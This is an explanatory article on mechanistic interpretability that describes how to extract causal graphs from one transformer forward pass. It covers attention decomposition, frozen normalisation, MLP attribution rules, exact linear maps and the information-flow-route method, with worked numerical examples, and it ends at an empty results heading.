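# Extracting Causal Graphs of a Neural Network's Computation from a Single Forward Pass

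## What one forward pass records and what it leaves out

A causal graph of a neural network's computation shows how the network got from one particular input to one particular output. Its nodes are activations, the numbers and vectors that the network computes along the way, and an arrow joins two of them when the earlier one was used to calculate the later one. A researcher can save and inspect every activation from a single forward pass, which is one run of the network from input to output with all the weights fixed. Several methods use these saved activations to estimate how much each earlier activation contributed to each later one, and keep the largest contributions as a recorded graph of that run.

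This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes finding the parts of a model that carry out a skill across a whole dataset of prompts from explaining the model's answer to one query. Recorded graphs explain the answer to one query. Most of them describe transformers, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other current language models.

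### Inside a transformer

A transformer first splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. The network then keeps one running vector at each token position. Each layer computes an output from these vectors and adds it to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector the residual stream and describes it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far.

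A layer has two parts, an attention block and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). If $h_{\ell-1}$ stands for the residual stream as it enters layer $\ell$, the layer computes

$$z_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = z_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(z_\ell).$$

Substituting each layer's formula into the next gives the state after $L$ layers as one long sum:

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big(\mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(z_\ell)\big).$$

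Most methods for building recorded graphs rely on this formula because, when a vector is exactly a sum, measuring the size of each term is meaningful.

Attention is the only step that moves information from one token position to another. Each attention block has several heads that run in parallel. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, the output of one head at position $i$ is

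$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\; x_j W_V W_O .$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$, and the sum stops at $i$ because a token has no access to later tokens. The learned matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ (for "value" and "output") determine what content moves from $j$ to $i$. The head computes the attention weights $a_{i,j}$ separately. It turns the vector at position $i$ into a query and the vector at each permitted position into a key, and the dot product of query and key scores how well the two match. A function called softmax then converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one. An earlier activation can therefore affect the head's output by supplying content through the value and output matrices, or by changing the attention weights through the queries and keys.

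The MLP processes each position separately. It multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix and applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, which gives the values of the neurons. There are typically four times as many neurons as residual stream dimensions. Each neuron's value scales a fixed vector specific to that neuron, and the MLP outputs the sum of these scaled vectors.

Before each block, the network also normalises the running vector by subtracting the mean of its entries, dividing by their standard deviation, and applying a learned scale and shift. Llama 2 and many other recent models skip the subtraction. Because the divisor depends on the whole vector, each term in the sum can be rescaled independently of the others only if one treats the divisor as a constant at its recorded value, which is called freezing.

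After the last layer, the network multiplies the vector at the final position by an "unembedding" matrix. This gives a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Newer models keep the running sum but change some of the formulas inside the blocks. For example, Llama 3 lets groups of heads share keys and values, and DeepSeek-V3 replaces many of its MLPs with a large set of smaller "experts", only a few of which run for any one token.

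### Almost everything is a parent

Every activation depends only on earlier activations, so the forward pass is a directed acyclic graph, meaning its arrows have a direction and never form a loop. An activation is a causal parent of any later activation it feeds into directly. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) explain in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers choose the nodes' level of detail to suit the explanation they are after. They may use whole attention heads and MLPs as nodes, use individual neurons, or give every component a separate node at each token position.

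The graphs are large even for modest inputs and models. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) treats each token's vector after each attention or MLP step as a node, and each operation that feeds into it as an edge. Its graph for a 100-token input and a model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 6,302 nodes and 5,022,103 edges. Nearly all the edges come from attention. There are 5,050 ways to pair a position with itself or an earlier one, and each of the 32 heads has an edge for every pair, so a layer has 161,600 attention edges. Carrying the vectors forward and running the MLP add only 300 more per layer. Thirty-one such layers have 5,018,900 edges, and the last layer adds 3,203 because only the final position matters for the prediction there.

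The long sum above suggests another way to draw the graph, with a direct edge from each component to every later component that receives its output. GPT-2 small, a 12-layer OpenAI model from 2019 that researchers in the field still usually study, has 12 heads and one MLP in each layer. A head in its last layer takes in the outputs of 132 earlier heads and 11 earlier MLPs, plus the embedding, at its own position and every position before it. Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so no permitted position drops out completely. The connections alone therefore reveal almost nothing about why the model gave the answer it did. *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) starts from the observation that all the edges are present in every forward pass but probably only a small portion of them matter for a given prediction, so the task is to find that portion.

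### Connection, contribution and the effect of a change

An earlier activation can "matter" to a later one in several senses. The architecture determines whether the two are connected. How much the earlier one contributed on this run depends on the recorded values and on the rule used to divide a result among its parents. The record doesn't show what would have happened if the earlier activation had been different, so finding out requires running the altered computation or estimating its result.

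Carrying it out means intervening: changing an activation partway through a run and letting the network recompute everything that depends on it. Ablation removes the activation. The crudest version sets it to zero. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, got noisy results that way, perhaps because later components rely on an activation's usual average as a kind of built-in constant, and they substituted an average over similar prompts instead. Patching replaces the activation with its value from another run. Conmy and colleagues prefer patching, on the argument that zeros and averages can push a network into states that no real input would produce. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, write the effect of patching a node $n$ as

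$$I(n) = \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(x^{\text{clean}} \mid \mathrm{do}(n \leftarrow n(x^{\text{noise}})))\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(x^{\text{clean}})\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the model, $x^{\text{clean}}$ the prompt under study, $x^{\text{noise}}$ the comparison prompt, and $\mathcal{L}$ a measure of the behaviour, such as the log probability of the right answer. The "do" marks an overwritten value. Kramár and colleagues call the size of this effect the node's "contribution", but it differs from the node's share in a sum.

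A made-up neuron shows how much these methods can disagree. It adds three inputs, $a = 4$, $b = -1$ and $c = 0$, and outputs the total if that is positive and zero otherwise, so on this run it outputs 3. All three inputs are parents if the graph follows the wiring. Dividing the total among the inputs assigns 4 to $a$, −1 to $b$ and 0 to $c$. Ablating $a$, by setting it to zero, lowers the output by only 3, although $a$ contributed 4, because the neuron replaces the negative total with zero. Ablating $c$ changes nothing because it is already zero, but replacing it with 2, its value on a different network input, raises the output to 5.

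Real models behave like this too. Wang and colleagues found attention heads in GPT-2 small that normally do little for a task but take it over when the heads that usually perform it are knocked out. Patching results also depend on the comparison prompt. In one standard task, GPT-2 small completes a range of years, and the usual comparison prompt has a start year ending in "01". Ferrando and Voita recorded which heads were active on both prompts and found little difference. They think this is expected, because a range whose start year ends in "01" still needs a later end year. When they changed the ending to "00", the heads known for this task became less important. They conclude that patching is fragile. A milder reading is that patching measures only what a component does for one prompt that it would not do for the comparison prompt, so the experimenter has to choose the comparison carefully.

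### Why not simply rerun the model?

Intervening on a component measures its effect directly, and people do this for a handful of components, but each intervention needs its own forward pass. Kramár and colleagues calculate that a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model, involves 2.7 billion neuron activations, so intervening on all of them would take 2.7 billion forward passes for one prompt. Intervening on every edge takes a lot of computation even in a small model. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges at the level of detail that Conmy and colleagues used, and *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) left repeated activation patching out of its tests on that model because of the computation required.

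Even a full sweep would change only one component at a time, and components interact. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) notes that a complete account would need an intervention on every possible subset of components, or $2^n$ forward passes for $n$ components. That is roughly $10^{47}$ passes for the 144 heads and 12 MLPs of GPT-2 small. Patching also needs a suitable comparison prompt, which *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes as feasible to construct for templated sentences but much harder for ordinary text.

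Gradients can estimate the effects of patching with less computation. A backward pass works from a chosen output back towards the input and computes how sensitive that output is to a tiny change in each activation. Attribution patching multiplies this sensitivity by the difference between the activation's values on the two prompts. It takes two forward passes and one backward pass, regardless of the number of edges. Because it uses a linear approximation to a nonlinear network, it can miss important nodes where the network is strongly nonlinear.

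Most single-pass methods don't use a second prompt, but they differ in what else they need. Some need only the saved values. Ferrando and Voita report that their method, which is one of these, took 5 seconds on a job that took 8 minutes with ACDC, the patching algorithm of Conmy and colleagues. Others also use gradients. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026), for example, scores an edge by multiplying the earlier activation by the sensitivity of the later one to it. A third group uses auxiliary models to first translate the activations into features, which are directions that often match a human concept.

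| What "single pass" means | Work after the pass | Extra cost | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One forward pass only | Arithmetic on saved activations and weights | Small | The graphs of Ferrando and Voita and of Kervadec and colleagues |
| One forward pass plus local recomputation | Redo one step, such as an attention softmax, with a changed input; leave the rest of the network alone | Less than two forward passes for all queries and keys together | The query and key correction of Kramár and colleagues |
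| One forward pass plus backward passes | Compute gradients from each chosen target back to its possible causes | About one backward pass per target | Edge scores in *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* |
| One forward pass with auxiliary models trained beforehand | Describe the activations as features, then score the links between features | Training the auxiliary models | The single-query graphs that Barez and colleagues survey |

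The categories overlap. The correction by Kramár and colleagues is part of a gradient method that uses two prompts, and feature graphs usually need backward passes as well. The phrase "single pass" fits the bottom row least well, because training the auxiliary models already required running the model over a great deal of text.

### Three tasks for testing the methods

Researchers need cases where they already have a fair idea of how the model gets its answer, and they often use the same few small tasks.

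In indirect object identification, a model predicts the missing last word of a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 such sentences. It gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, though the right name's average probability was only 49%. They traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads. Some detect that a name has occurred twice, some steer attention away from the repeated name, and some copy the remaining name to the output. The task is convenient because the answer is a single token and the names are easy to swap. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it partly because GPT-2 small gets some prompts wrong, about a fifth of them in that study.

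*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) introduced the greater-than task. A typical prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and any two-digit ending above 32 is correct. The score is the total probability of the endings above the start year minus the total probability of the rest. GPT-2 small's average score over 10,000 prompts was 81.7%. Attention heads carry the start year to the end of the sentence, and MLPs in the last four layers raise the probability of later years, so this task relies on the MLPs, while the task with names largely does not. ACDC kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 edges for the greater-than task, all of which earlier manual work had already found.

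Induction means copying a repeated pattern. If the text contains token A followed by token B, and A appears again, the model predicts B. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it favours "sat". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a mechanism that needs two heads in different layers. The earlier head copies information about each token into the next position, so B's position now holds information about A. When A appears again, the later head's query matches that information, and the head attends to B and raises its probability. This works for any A and B, including random tokens, so the model cannot be reciting a memorised phrase. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that one layer is not enough because B and the second A share no information at the start. The earlier head mainly changes where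 the later head attends, while the content that reaches the output comes from B, so a graph that follows only the content can leave the earlier head out.

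## Dividing an activation among its parents

A transformer builds each residual stream vector by addition, so a researcher with the saved activations can write any such vector as a sum with one term per parent. Dividing one of those terms further is harder, because the researcher must carry the sum back through steps that are not additive.

### The sum inside one layer

Let $x_i$ be the residual stream vector at position $i$ as it enters a layer. Write $v_j^k$ for the transformed value vector, the product of the normalised vector at position $j$ and head $k$'s value and output matrices. With $a_{i,j}^k$ as the attention weight, the vector that leaves the layer is

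$$y_i = x_i + \sum_{k}\sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}^{k}\, v_j^{k} + b + \mathrm{MLP}(z_i).$$

Here $z_i$ is the sum of every term before the last, and $b$ collects constant bias vectors, which many recent models lack. Code usually joins the heads' outputs end to end and multiplies them by one large output matrix. Ferrando and Voita split that matrix into one block per head, which gives the same total. At the 100th token in GPT-2 small, 12 heads each read from 100 positions, so a layer's sum has 1,200 attention terms, plus the previous value, the MLP output and the bias. The equality is exact and requires no assumption about how the model works.

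Suppose a layer has one head and two source tokens, with attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The transformed value vectors are $(0.1, 0)$ and $(0, 5)$, the previous value is $(1, 0)$, and the MLP outputs $(-0.5, 1)$. The new vector is

$$(1, 0) + (0.09, 0) + (0, 0.5) + (-0.5, 1) = (0.59, 1.5).$$

The token with 90% of the attention supplied a vector of length 0.09, while the token with 10% supplied one of length 0.5.

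Many early studies of attention looked only at the weights and would have ranked these two tokens in the wrong order. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of the weighted vector instead. They applied this to BERT, an older Google language model, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT's heads often put very large weights on a separator token that marks the end of a passage, yet changing those weights had no effect on the model's predictions. A graph drawn from attention weights alone would therefore give the separator some of its thickest arrows. But the separator's transformed vectors tend to be short where its weights are large, so the products stay small. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for the separator, against −0.06 for ordinary tokens. Common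 words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, although their attention weights were no smaller.

Length is also a flawed measure, because lengths don't add up. The vectors $(4, 0)$ and $(-3, 0)$ have lengths 4 and 3, but their sum has length 1. Dot products with a fixed direction avoid this problem, since the terms' dot products add up to the dot product of their sum. If the unembedding matrix assigns that direction to a particular token, each term's dot product is its contribution to the token's logit. This is direct logit attribution, and it works on the final residual stream after accounting for the last normalisation step.

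### What has to stay constant between layers

The vector at source position $j$ may itself be a sum of components $c_1, c_2, \dots$, such as the embedding and the outputs of earlier heads. To measure how much each component contributed to what a later head copied from $j$, we want to pass the components through the head separately. We can do this with the value and output matrices because multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each part and adding. But the attention weight, like the normalisation divisor, depends on whole vectors, so we have to freeze it too.

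If $s_j$ is the recorded divisor and $\gamma$ the learned scale, then for a model that skips the mean subtraction, and with the head index left out,

$$a_{i,j}\, v_j = \sum_m \frac{a_{i,j}}{s_j}\,(c_m \odot \gamma)\, W_V W_O ,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. Every component now has its own term, and the terms add up to the recorded value. Repeating the step layer by layer carries the division back to the input tokens, provided that one also finds some way to treat the MLPs. The linearity assumption is the belief that such a sum, with its frozen constants, is a fair description of how the parents produced the activation.

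The sum is correct even though it gives no credit for effects through the queries and keys, such as the earlier head's influence on where the later head attends in an induction circuit. Because the constants come from the run itself, the sum is guaranteed to match that run, so the match doesn't test the assumption. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces computations in an image-generating diffusion model, is a clear example. It replaces each attention block with a version that has frozen attention weights, then adds an error term equal to the difference between the original block's output and the replacement's. This makes the match exact by definition on the recorded input.

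### When the divisor changes

Normalisation seems the safest operation to freeze. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) folds the mean subtraction and the learned scale into the neighbouring weight matrices, leaving only the divisor, a single number that depends on the input. The divisor rescales all contributions to one later component equally, so it cannot change their ranking. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), which studies a small transformer trained on the board game Othello, also treats the standard deviation as a constant and notes that this leaves the computed result unchanged.

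Both points are correct for the recorded run. To see what happens off it, take a residual stream with two components, $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 4)$, and divide by the root mean square of the entries. The sum is $(3, 4)$, with root mean square

$$\sqrt{\frac{3^2 + 4^2}{2}} \approx 3.54 ,$$

so the first component becomes $3/3.54 \approx 0.85$ and the second becomes 1.13. Now remove the second component. The root mean square of $(3, 0)$ is 2.12, so the first component becomes $3/2.12 \approx 1.41$. The frozen calculation still gives 0.85, because it goes on dividing by 3.54. It also assigns $(0, 4)$ a contribution of exactly zero to the first entry, although removing $(0, 4)$ raises that entry by two thirds.

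An account of a run can reproduce every recorded value exactly and still mispredict what happens when something changes. Every method for building recorded graphs has this problem, whatever it freezes.

Real residual streams can be far more lopsided than this. In *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied 12 public models with 1.2 to 397 billion parameters, all of which mix standard attention layers with kinds that need less compute. Every model had massive activations, which are a handful of entries at particular tokens that exceed typical values by several orders of magnitude. The component that writes such an entry largely sets the divisor for everything else at that position. If the 4 in the example were 400, the first entry would be about 0.01 with the second component present and 1.41 without it.

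Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, worked out what a changed divisor does to the output when a researcher ablates a head in the last layer. Write $S$ and $S'$ for the divisor before and after, and $\Delta D$ for the change in the head's own contribution to the right token's logit, measured with the old divisor. Then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta D .$$

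The first term rescales the whole logit, most of which usually comes from other components. If the logit is 15, the removed head contributed 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02, the logit changes by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$. Holding the divisor fixed would give −0.5, more than twice the actual loss. Rushing and Nanda tested one head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, on the 2% of tokens where it contributed most. The divisor shrank on 91% of those tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, and on all of them when they set the head's output to zero. They estimate that the divisor may account for 30% of self-repair, the tendency of the rest of the network to make up for an ablated component.

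Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the error from freezing the divisor across a whole model. For every attention head in GPT-2 small, on 1,000 passages of 512 tokens, they computed the head's contribution to the correct token's logit with the final divisor frozen. They compared this with the true effect, which they found by subtracting the head's output from the final residual stream and recomputing the divisor. The two results differed by 49% of the average size of the true effect. The final normalisation causes all of this error, since no other step comes between the residual stream and the logits. They also retrained GPT-2 to run with constant divisors, which made it only slightly less accurate at predicting text, and found no discrepancy in the retrained model.

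Frozen attributions may still identify the heads that matter most despite an error of that size. Rushing and Nanda's first term depends on the full logit, so it can greatly distort the figure for a head that contributes little while barely changing the figure for one of the few large contributors. Baroni and colleagues also found that removing normalisation did not make attribution patching, the gradient estimate of patching effects, any more accurate. They suspect that the network's other nonlinear steps cause the inaccuracy.

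### Why a neuron has no unique split

An MLP neuron adds up its inputs and applies a nonlinear function $g$ to the total. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, explain why earlier work based on vector lengths had left the MLP out: in general, $g$ of a sum is not the sum of $g$ applied to each part. Take a neuron that uses ReLU, the function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. It has two parents that each supply 2 and a bias of −3:

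$$\mathrm{ReLU}(2 + 2 - 3) = 1, \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-3) = 4 .$$

Applying the function to each input separately gives the wrong total, so one needs a rule for dividing the 1, and reasonable rules disagree.

| Rule | First parent | Second parent | Bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share the output equally between the parents | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Remove each item in turn and record the drop in output | 1 | 1 | −3 | −1 |
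| Multiply each item by the neuron's slope, which is 1 here | 2 | 2 | −3 | 1 |

Equal sharing gives identical parents equal scores that sum to the output. Read as a forecast, though, the 0.5 implies that half the output would survive the loss of one parent, when none does. The removal scores correctly predict this loss, but they count the same unit of output twice because each parent was necessary. Multiplying by the slope also gives scores that sum to the output, but as forecasts they imply that removing a parent would lower the output to −1, which ReLU cannot produce.

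More careful rules don't settle how to divide the activation either. Kobayashi and colleagues use integrated gradients, a standard technique that raises the inputs gradually from a baseline, here zero, to their actual values and averages the slope along the way. If the bias stays at −3 throughout, the neuron outputs zero for the first three quarters of the path and has a slope of 1 for the last quarter, so each parent gets a quarter of 2, or 0.5. If the bias also moves from zero to −3, the total is positive all the way and the shares are 2, 2 and −3. The same rule therefore produces both the first and the last row of the table, depending only on how the bias is treated.

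Researchers get around this in three ways. Ferrando and Voita treat the MLP's whole output as a single term and do not divide it among the parts of the MLP's input. This avoids an arbitrary rule, but they point out that MLPs then tend to look more important than attention heads, partly because a head is a smaller component than an MLP.

Another option is to divide the output using a rule, as Kobayashi and colleagues do. They ranked input tokens by contribution before and after including the MLP, and measured the change as one minus the rank correlation. The average over layers was 0.21 in BERT and 0.15 in GPT-2, so the MLPs reorder the tokens' contributions somewhat, and a graph that treats each MLP as a single unit misses this. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a softmax to divide each neuron's output.

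The last option is to replace the MLP with a trained model that is easier to divide. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) does this with transcoders, and also freezes the attention weights and normalisation divisors.

### Exact linear maps of a whole model

Freezing every nonlinear step at once turns the entire model into a linear function for one prompt. Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, did this for Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3. The method relies on the fact that each nonlinear step in these models has the form $A(x)\,x$, a matrix that depends on the input times the input itself. Normalisation is the input times one over its divisor, and attention is the value vectors times the attention weights. Swish, a smooth relative of ReLU, is $u \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(\beta u)$, so it is its input $u$ times a gate between zero and one. With all the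 $A(x)$ terms frozen at their recorded values, the model's final vector is

$$y^* = \sum_{i} J_i(x^*)\, x_i^* ,$$

with one matrix $J_i$ for each input token's embedding $x_i^*$. In Llama 3.2 3B each matrix has 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns, and computing all of them for an eight-token prompt took about 10 seconds.

Golden reports that the reconstruction has a relative error below $10^{-13}$ in 64-bit arithmetic, which is the level of rounding error, for models up to Qwen 3 14B. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), includes a compressed Llama 3.3 70B and reports errors of about $10^{-6}$ in 32-bit arithmetic. Multiplying the ordinary matrix of derivatives by the same input gives a result far from the output.

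This shows that the sum includes everything that went into the final vector on that run, and the same holds for each intermediate layer. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the matrices' strongest output directions in Llama 3.2 3B also correspond to plausible next words such as "most" and "first". In a few pilot trials, Golden took a matrix computed from the phrase "The Golden Gate" and mixed its output into a model's activations on an unrelated sentence. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. The matrix appears to carry information about the phrase it came from, though three printed examples are limited evidence.

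Golden states that these matrices describe the model accurately only at the exact point where they were computed, and that they would be extremely different a short distance away. The earlier version called the models "locally linear", which normally means linear throughout some neighbourhood. The later one calls them "pointwise" linear, which is more accurate.

A map that reproduces a recorded value exactly can still predict even small changes poorly. Let $f(x) = x^2$, with a recorded run at $x = 3$, where the output is 9. If we write the function as $x \cdot x$ and freeze one factor at 3, we get the map $3x$, which gives exactly 9. Its slope is 3, half the function's true slope of 6 at that point. The true slope does not reconstruct the output, since $6 \times 3 = 18$, but it predicts small changes better. When the input rises to 3.1, the true output is 9.61. The frozen map gives 9.3, while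 using the true slope to predict the change from 9 gives 9.6.

Ameisen and colleagues warn that their substitute model may not use the same mechanisms as the original, even though it matches every recorded activation and output on the prompt. They compare it to a Taylor approximation, which is close to a function near one point and becomes less accurate further away. This comparison is too generous for frozen attention, because a Taylor approximation has the right slope at its starting point, while a frozen model ignores how even a small change would shift the attention weights.

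The exact map is also not unique. Llama's MLPs use SwiGLU, which multiplies two functions of the same input. Golden's earlier version freezes one of them and passes all the credit through the other. If the two values on a run are 3 and 4, freezing the 3 credits the whole product of 12 to whatever produced the 4, and freezing the 4 does the reverse. Both choices reproduce 12, so exactness can't decide between them. *Dual Path Attribution*, by Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, also linearises SwiGLU transformers. It separates the computation into pathways and sends a chosen token's output direction back along them. It evaluates the result by its faithfulness on standard benchmarks, which is a better test than whether the parts sum to the activation.

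*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on what can be learned from attribution scores that add up. It covers methods, such as integrated gradients, whose scores sum to the difference between a model's output and its output at a baseline, and which treat each input separately whenever the model does. For model classes as rich as ordinary neural networks, a person who sees only these scores cannot in general do better than random guessing at how the output responds to a change in one input. This is a worst case over all the models that could have produced the same scores, and it does not cover frozen decompositions that use no baseline.

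The neuron above shows how the problem arises. With its bias held at −3, integrated gradients assigns 0.5 to each of its two parents. It also assigns 0.5 to each parent of a second neuron that computes $(2 + 2)/4 = 1$. If the first parent rises from 2 to 3, the first neuron's output doubles to 2, while the second's rises to 1.25. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend evaluating the model repeatedly on changed inputs, and here one extra evaluation distinguishes the two neurons.

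## Tracing backward from the output through the strongest parents

Complete sums have too many terms to read, so researchers draw graphs that keep only the largest contributions. *VISIT* (Katz and Belinkov, 2023) presents an early graph of this kind, drawn from one forward pass of GPT-2. Its nodes are intermediate vectors and small groups of neurons. The tool ranks connections by attention weight where a head reads from earlier tokens, by activation where a neuron fires, and by length where the network adds vectors. At each step it shows only the highest-ranked connections.

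The tool also labels each node with a word using the "logit lens", which applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix to an intermediate vector to find the token that vector makes most likely. For the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of", the logit lens probability of "Tokyo" was below 1% before one attention block and 25% after it. The block's two largest heads had the labels "Yamato" and "cities".

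Katz and Belinkov assume that the most active neurons determine the prediction. They acknowledge that a graph without the less active ones could mislead, and they ran no interventions to check. One of their own findings casts some doubt on the assumption. Each of the last six layers of GPT-2 medium has at least one MLP neuron that was among the layer's 100 most active, out of 4,096, more than 85% of the time. The output vectors of these neurons are unusually long but don't strongly favour any particular tokens, so the neurons probably have little effect on the prediction. Ranking neurons by activation will still put them in the graph for almost every prompt.

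### The backward search

Information flow routes, the 2024 method of Ferrando and Voita, uses one scoring rule for every connection. Each token position has two nodes per layer, one for the residual stream after the attention block and one for the residual stream after the MLP. The search works as follows:

1. Start with the residual stream vector above the last layer, at the position whose prediction needs explaining.
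2. Write this vector as the sum of the vectors that flow into it, and give each one an importance score. The scores for one node add up to one.
3. Keep every connection whose score exceeds a threshold $\tau$, along with the earlier node it comes from.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each node just added, until the search reaches the input embeddings.

A node after an MLP has two incoming vectors, the previous value of the residual stream and the MLP's output. A node after an attention block has the previous value plus one vector for every combination of head and source position. Ferrando and Voita drop the per-head vectors that score below the threshold and rescale the rest. They then add the scores of heads that connect the same two positions, so one arrow in the graph can stand for several heads.

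Since the scores at a node add up to one, the threshold limits how many vectors can be kept there. The published example graphs for GPT-2 small use a threshold of 0.04, which limits the number to 24, no matter how long the prompt is. This favours heads that concentrate on a few tokens. Suppose one head has connections to 100 tokens that each score 0.001, while another has a single connection that scores 0.05. The first head is dropped, even though its total score of 0.10 is twice as high, and the second is kept.

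The threshold also compares a parent only with the other parents of the same node, regardless of how much that node contributes to the output. Two consecutive arrows with scores of 0.05 both pass a threshold of 0.04, although the path through them supplies only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the final vector. A parent that directly supplies 3% of the final vector is dropped. The graph can therefore include a long chain that contributes very little to the output while omitting a direct link that contributes more.

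### Scoring a parent by its closeness to the sum

The importance score comes from *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022). Its method, ALTI, ranks input words by their influence on BERT and similar models. ALTI multiplies the scores from layer to layer, a step not used in information flow routes.

Kobayashi and colleagues had already scored each vector by its length. Ferrando and colleagues had two objections to this. The vectors that an attention block adds together point in quite different directions, and length ignores direction. Transformer vectors also tend to have a few entries with very large values, which dominate the usual Euclidean length because it squares every entry. ALTI instead measures how close each vector is to the sum, using Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between entries. For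 $y = z_1 + \dots + z_m$,

$$\mathrm{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max\big(0,\; \lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert z_j - y \rVert_1\big), \qquad \mathrm{importance}(z_j, y) = \frac{\mathrm{proximity}(z_j, y)}{\sum_k \mathrm{proximity}(z_k, y)} .$$

A vector of zeros is at distance $\lVert y \rVert_1$ from $y$, so its proximity is zero and it contributes nothing. Any vector further away would have a negative proximity, which the formula replaces with zero.

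Take three parents, $(3, 1)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, whose sum is $(3, 1)$. The Manhattan length of the sum is 4.

| Parent | Distance from the sum | Proximity | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(3, 1)$ | 0 | 4 | 0.8 |
| $(0, 1)$ | 3 | 1 | 0.2 |
| $(0, -1)$ | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The third parent cancels the second but is missing from the graph at any threshold. Removing the second parent would change the sum to $(3, 0)$, and removing the third would change it to $(3, 2)$, so the sum depends equally on both. The graph assigns $(0, 1)$ a fifth of the result and does not show that another parent cancelled it. The remaining parents add up to $(3, 2)$, which is not the recorded vector. Scoring by Euclidean length would have given 0.61, 0.19 and 0.19 and kept all three.

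In each entry where the sum is positive, a parent's value adds to its score in full if it lies between zero and the sum. If the value is larger than the sum, the parent's score rises by the sum minus the excess. A negative value lowers the score by its full size. If no parent overshoots or opposes the sum in any entry, each parent's importance is its share of the sum. Large opposing parents can give odd results. For example, parents of 10, −7 and 1 add up to 4. The first two are 6 and 11 away from the sum, so both score zero, and the parent that supplied 1 gets all the importance.

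Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, which makes such an extreme case unlikely. But a parent still disappears whenever it opposes the sum more than it supports it. This could hide heads like those Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, which lower the score of the correct name in the indirect object task. *VISIT* shows every head in a block, however small its contribution, and its graph of layer 10 includes one of these heads, with "Mary" at the bottom of its token ranking.

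Scoring by length keeps opposing parents, but small ones can still drop out. *InTraVisTo* (Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that works backward from the top layer, divides the flow by relative vector length, and can hide all but the strongest attention connections. The paper applies it to a mistake by Mistral 7B, an open model. Asked to reverse the digits of 13843234, the model wrote 43234381 instead of 43234831. In the 29th of its 32 layers, an MLP's output favoured the correct digit, 8, where the model wrote 3. This MLP had 1.7% of the flow, slightly less than any other component in its layer, so a strict cut-off would have removed it first.

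Brunello and colleagues then inserted the vector for "8" into the computation. The model wrote the 8 in the right place but also added an extra 3 at the end. This is weak evidence about the cause of the mistake, because inserting a token's own vector would probably make the model write that token anyway.

### Results on GPT-2 and Llama 2

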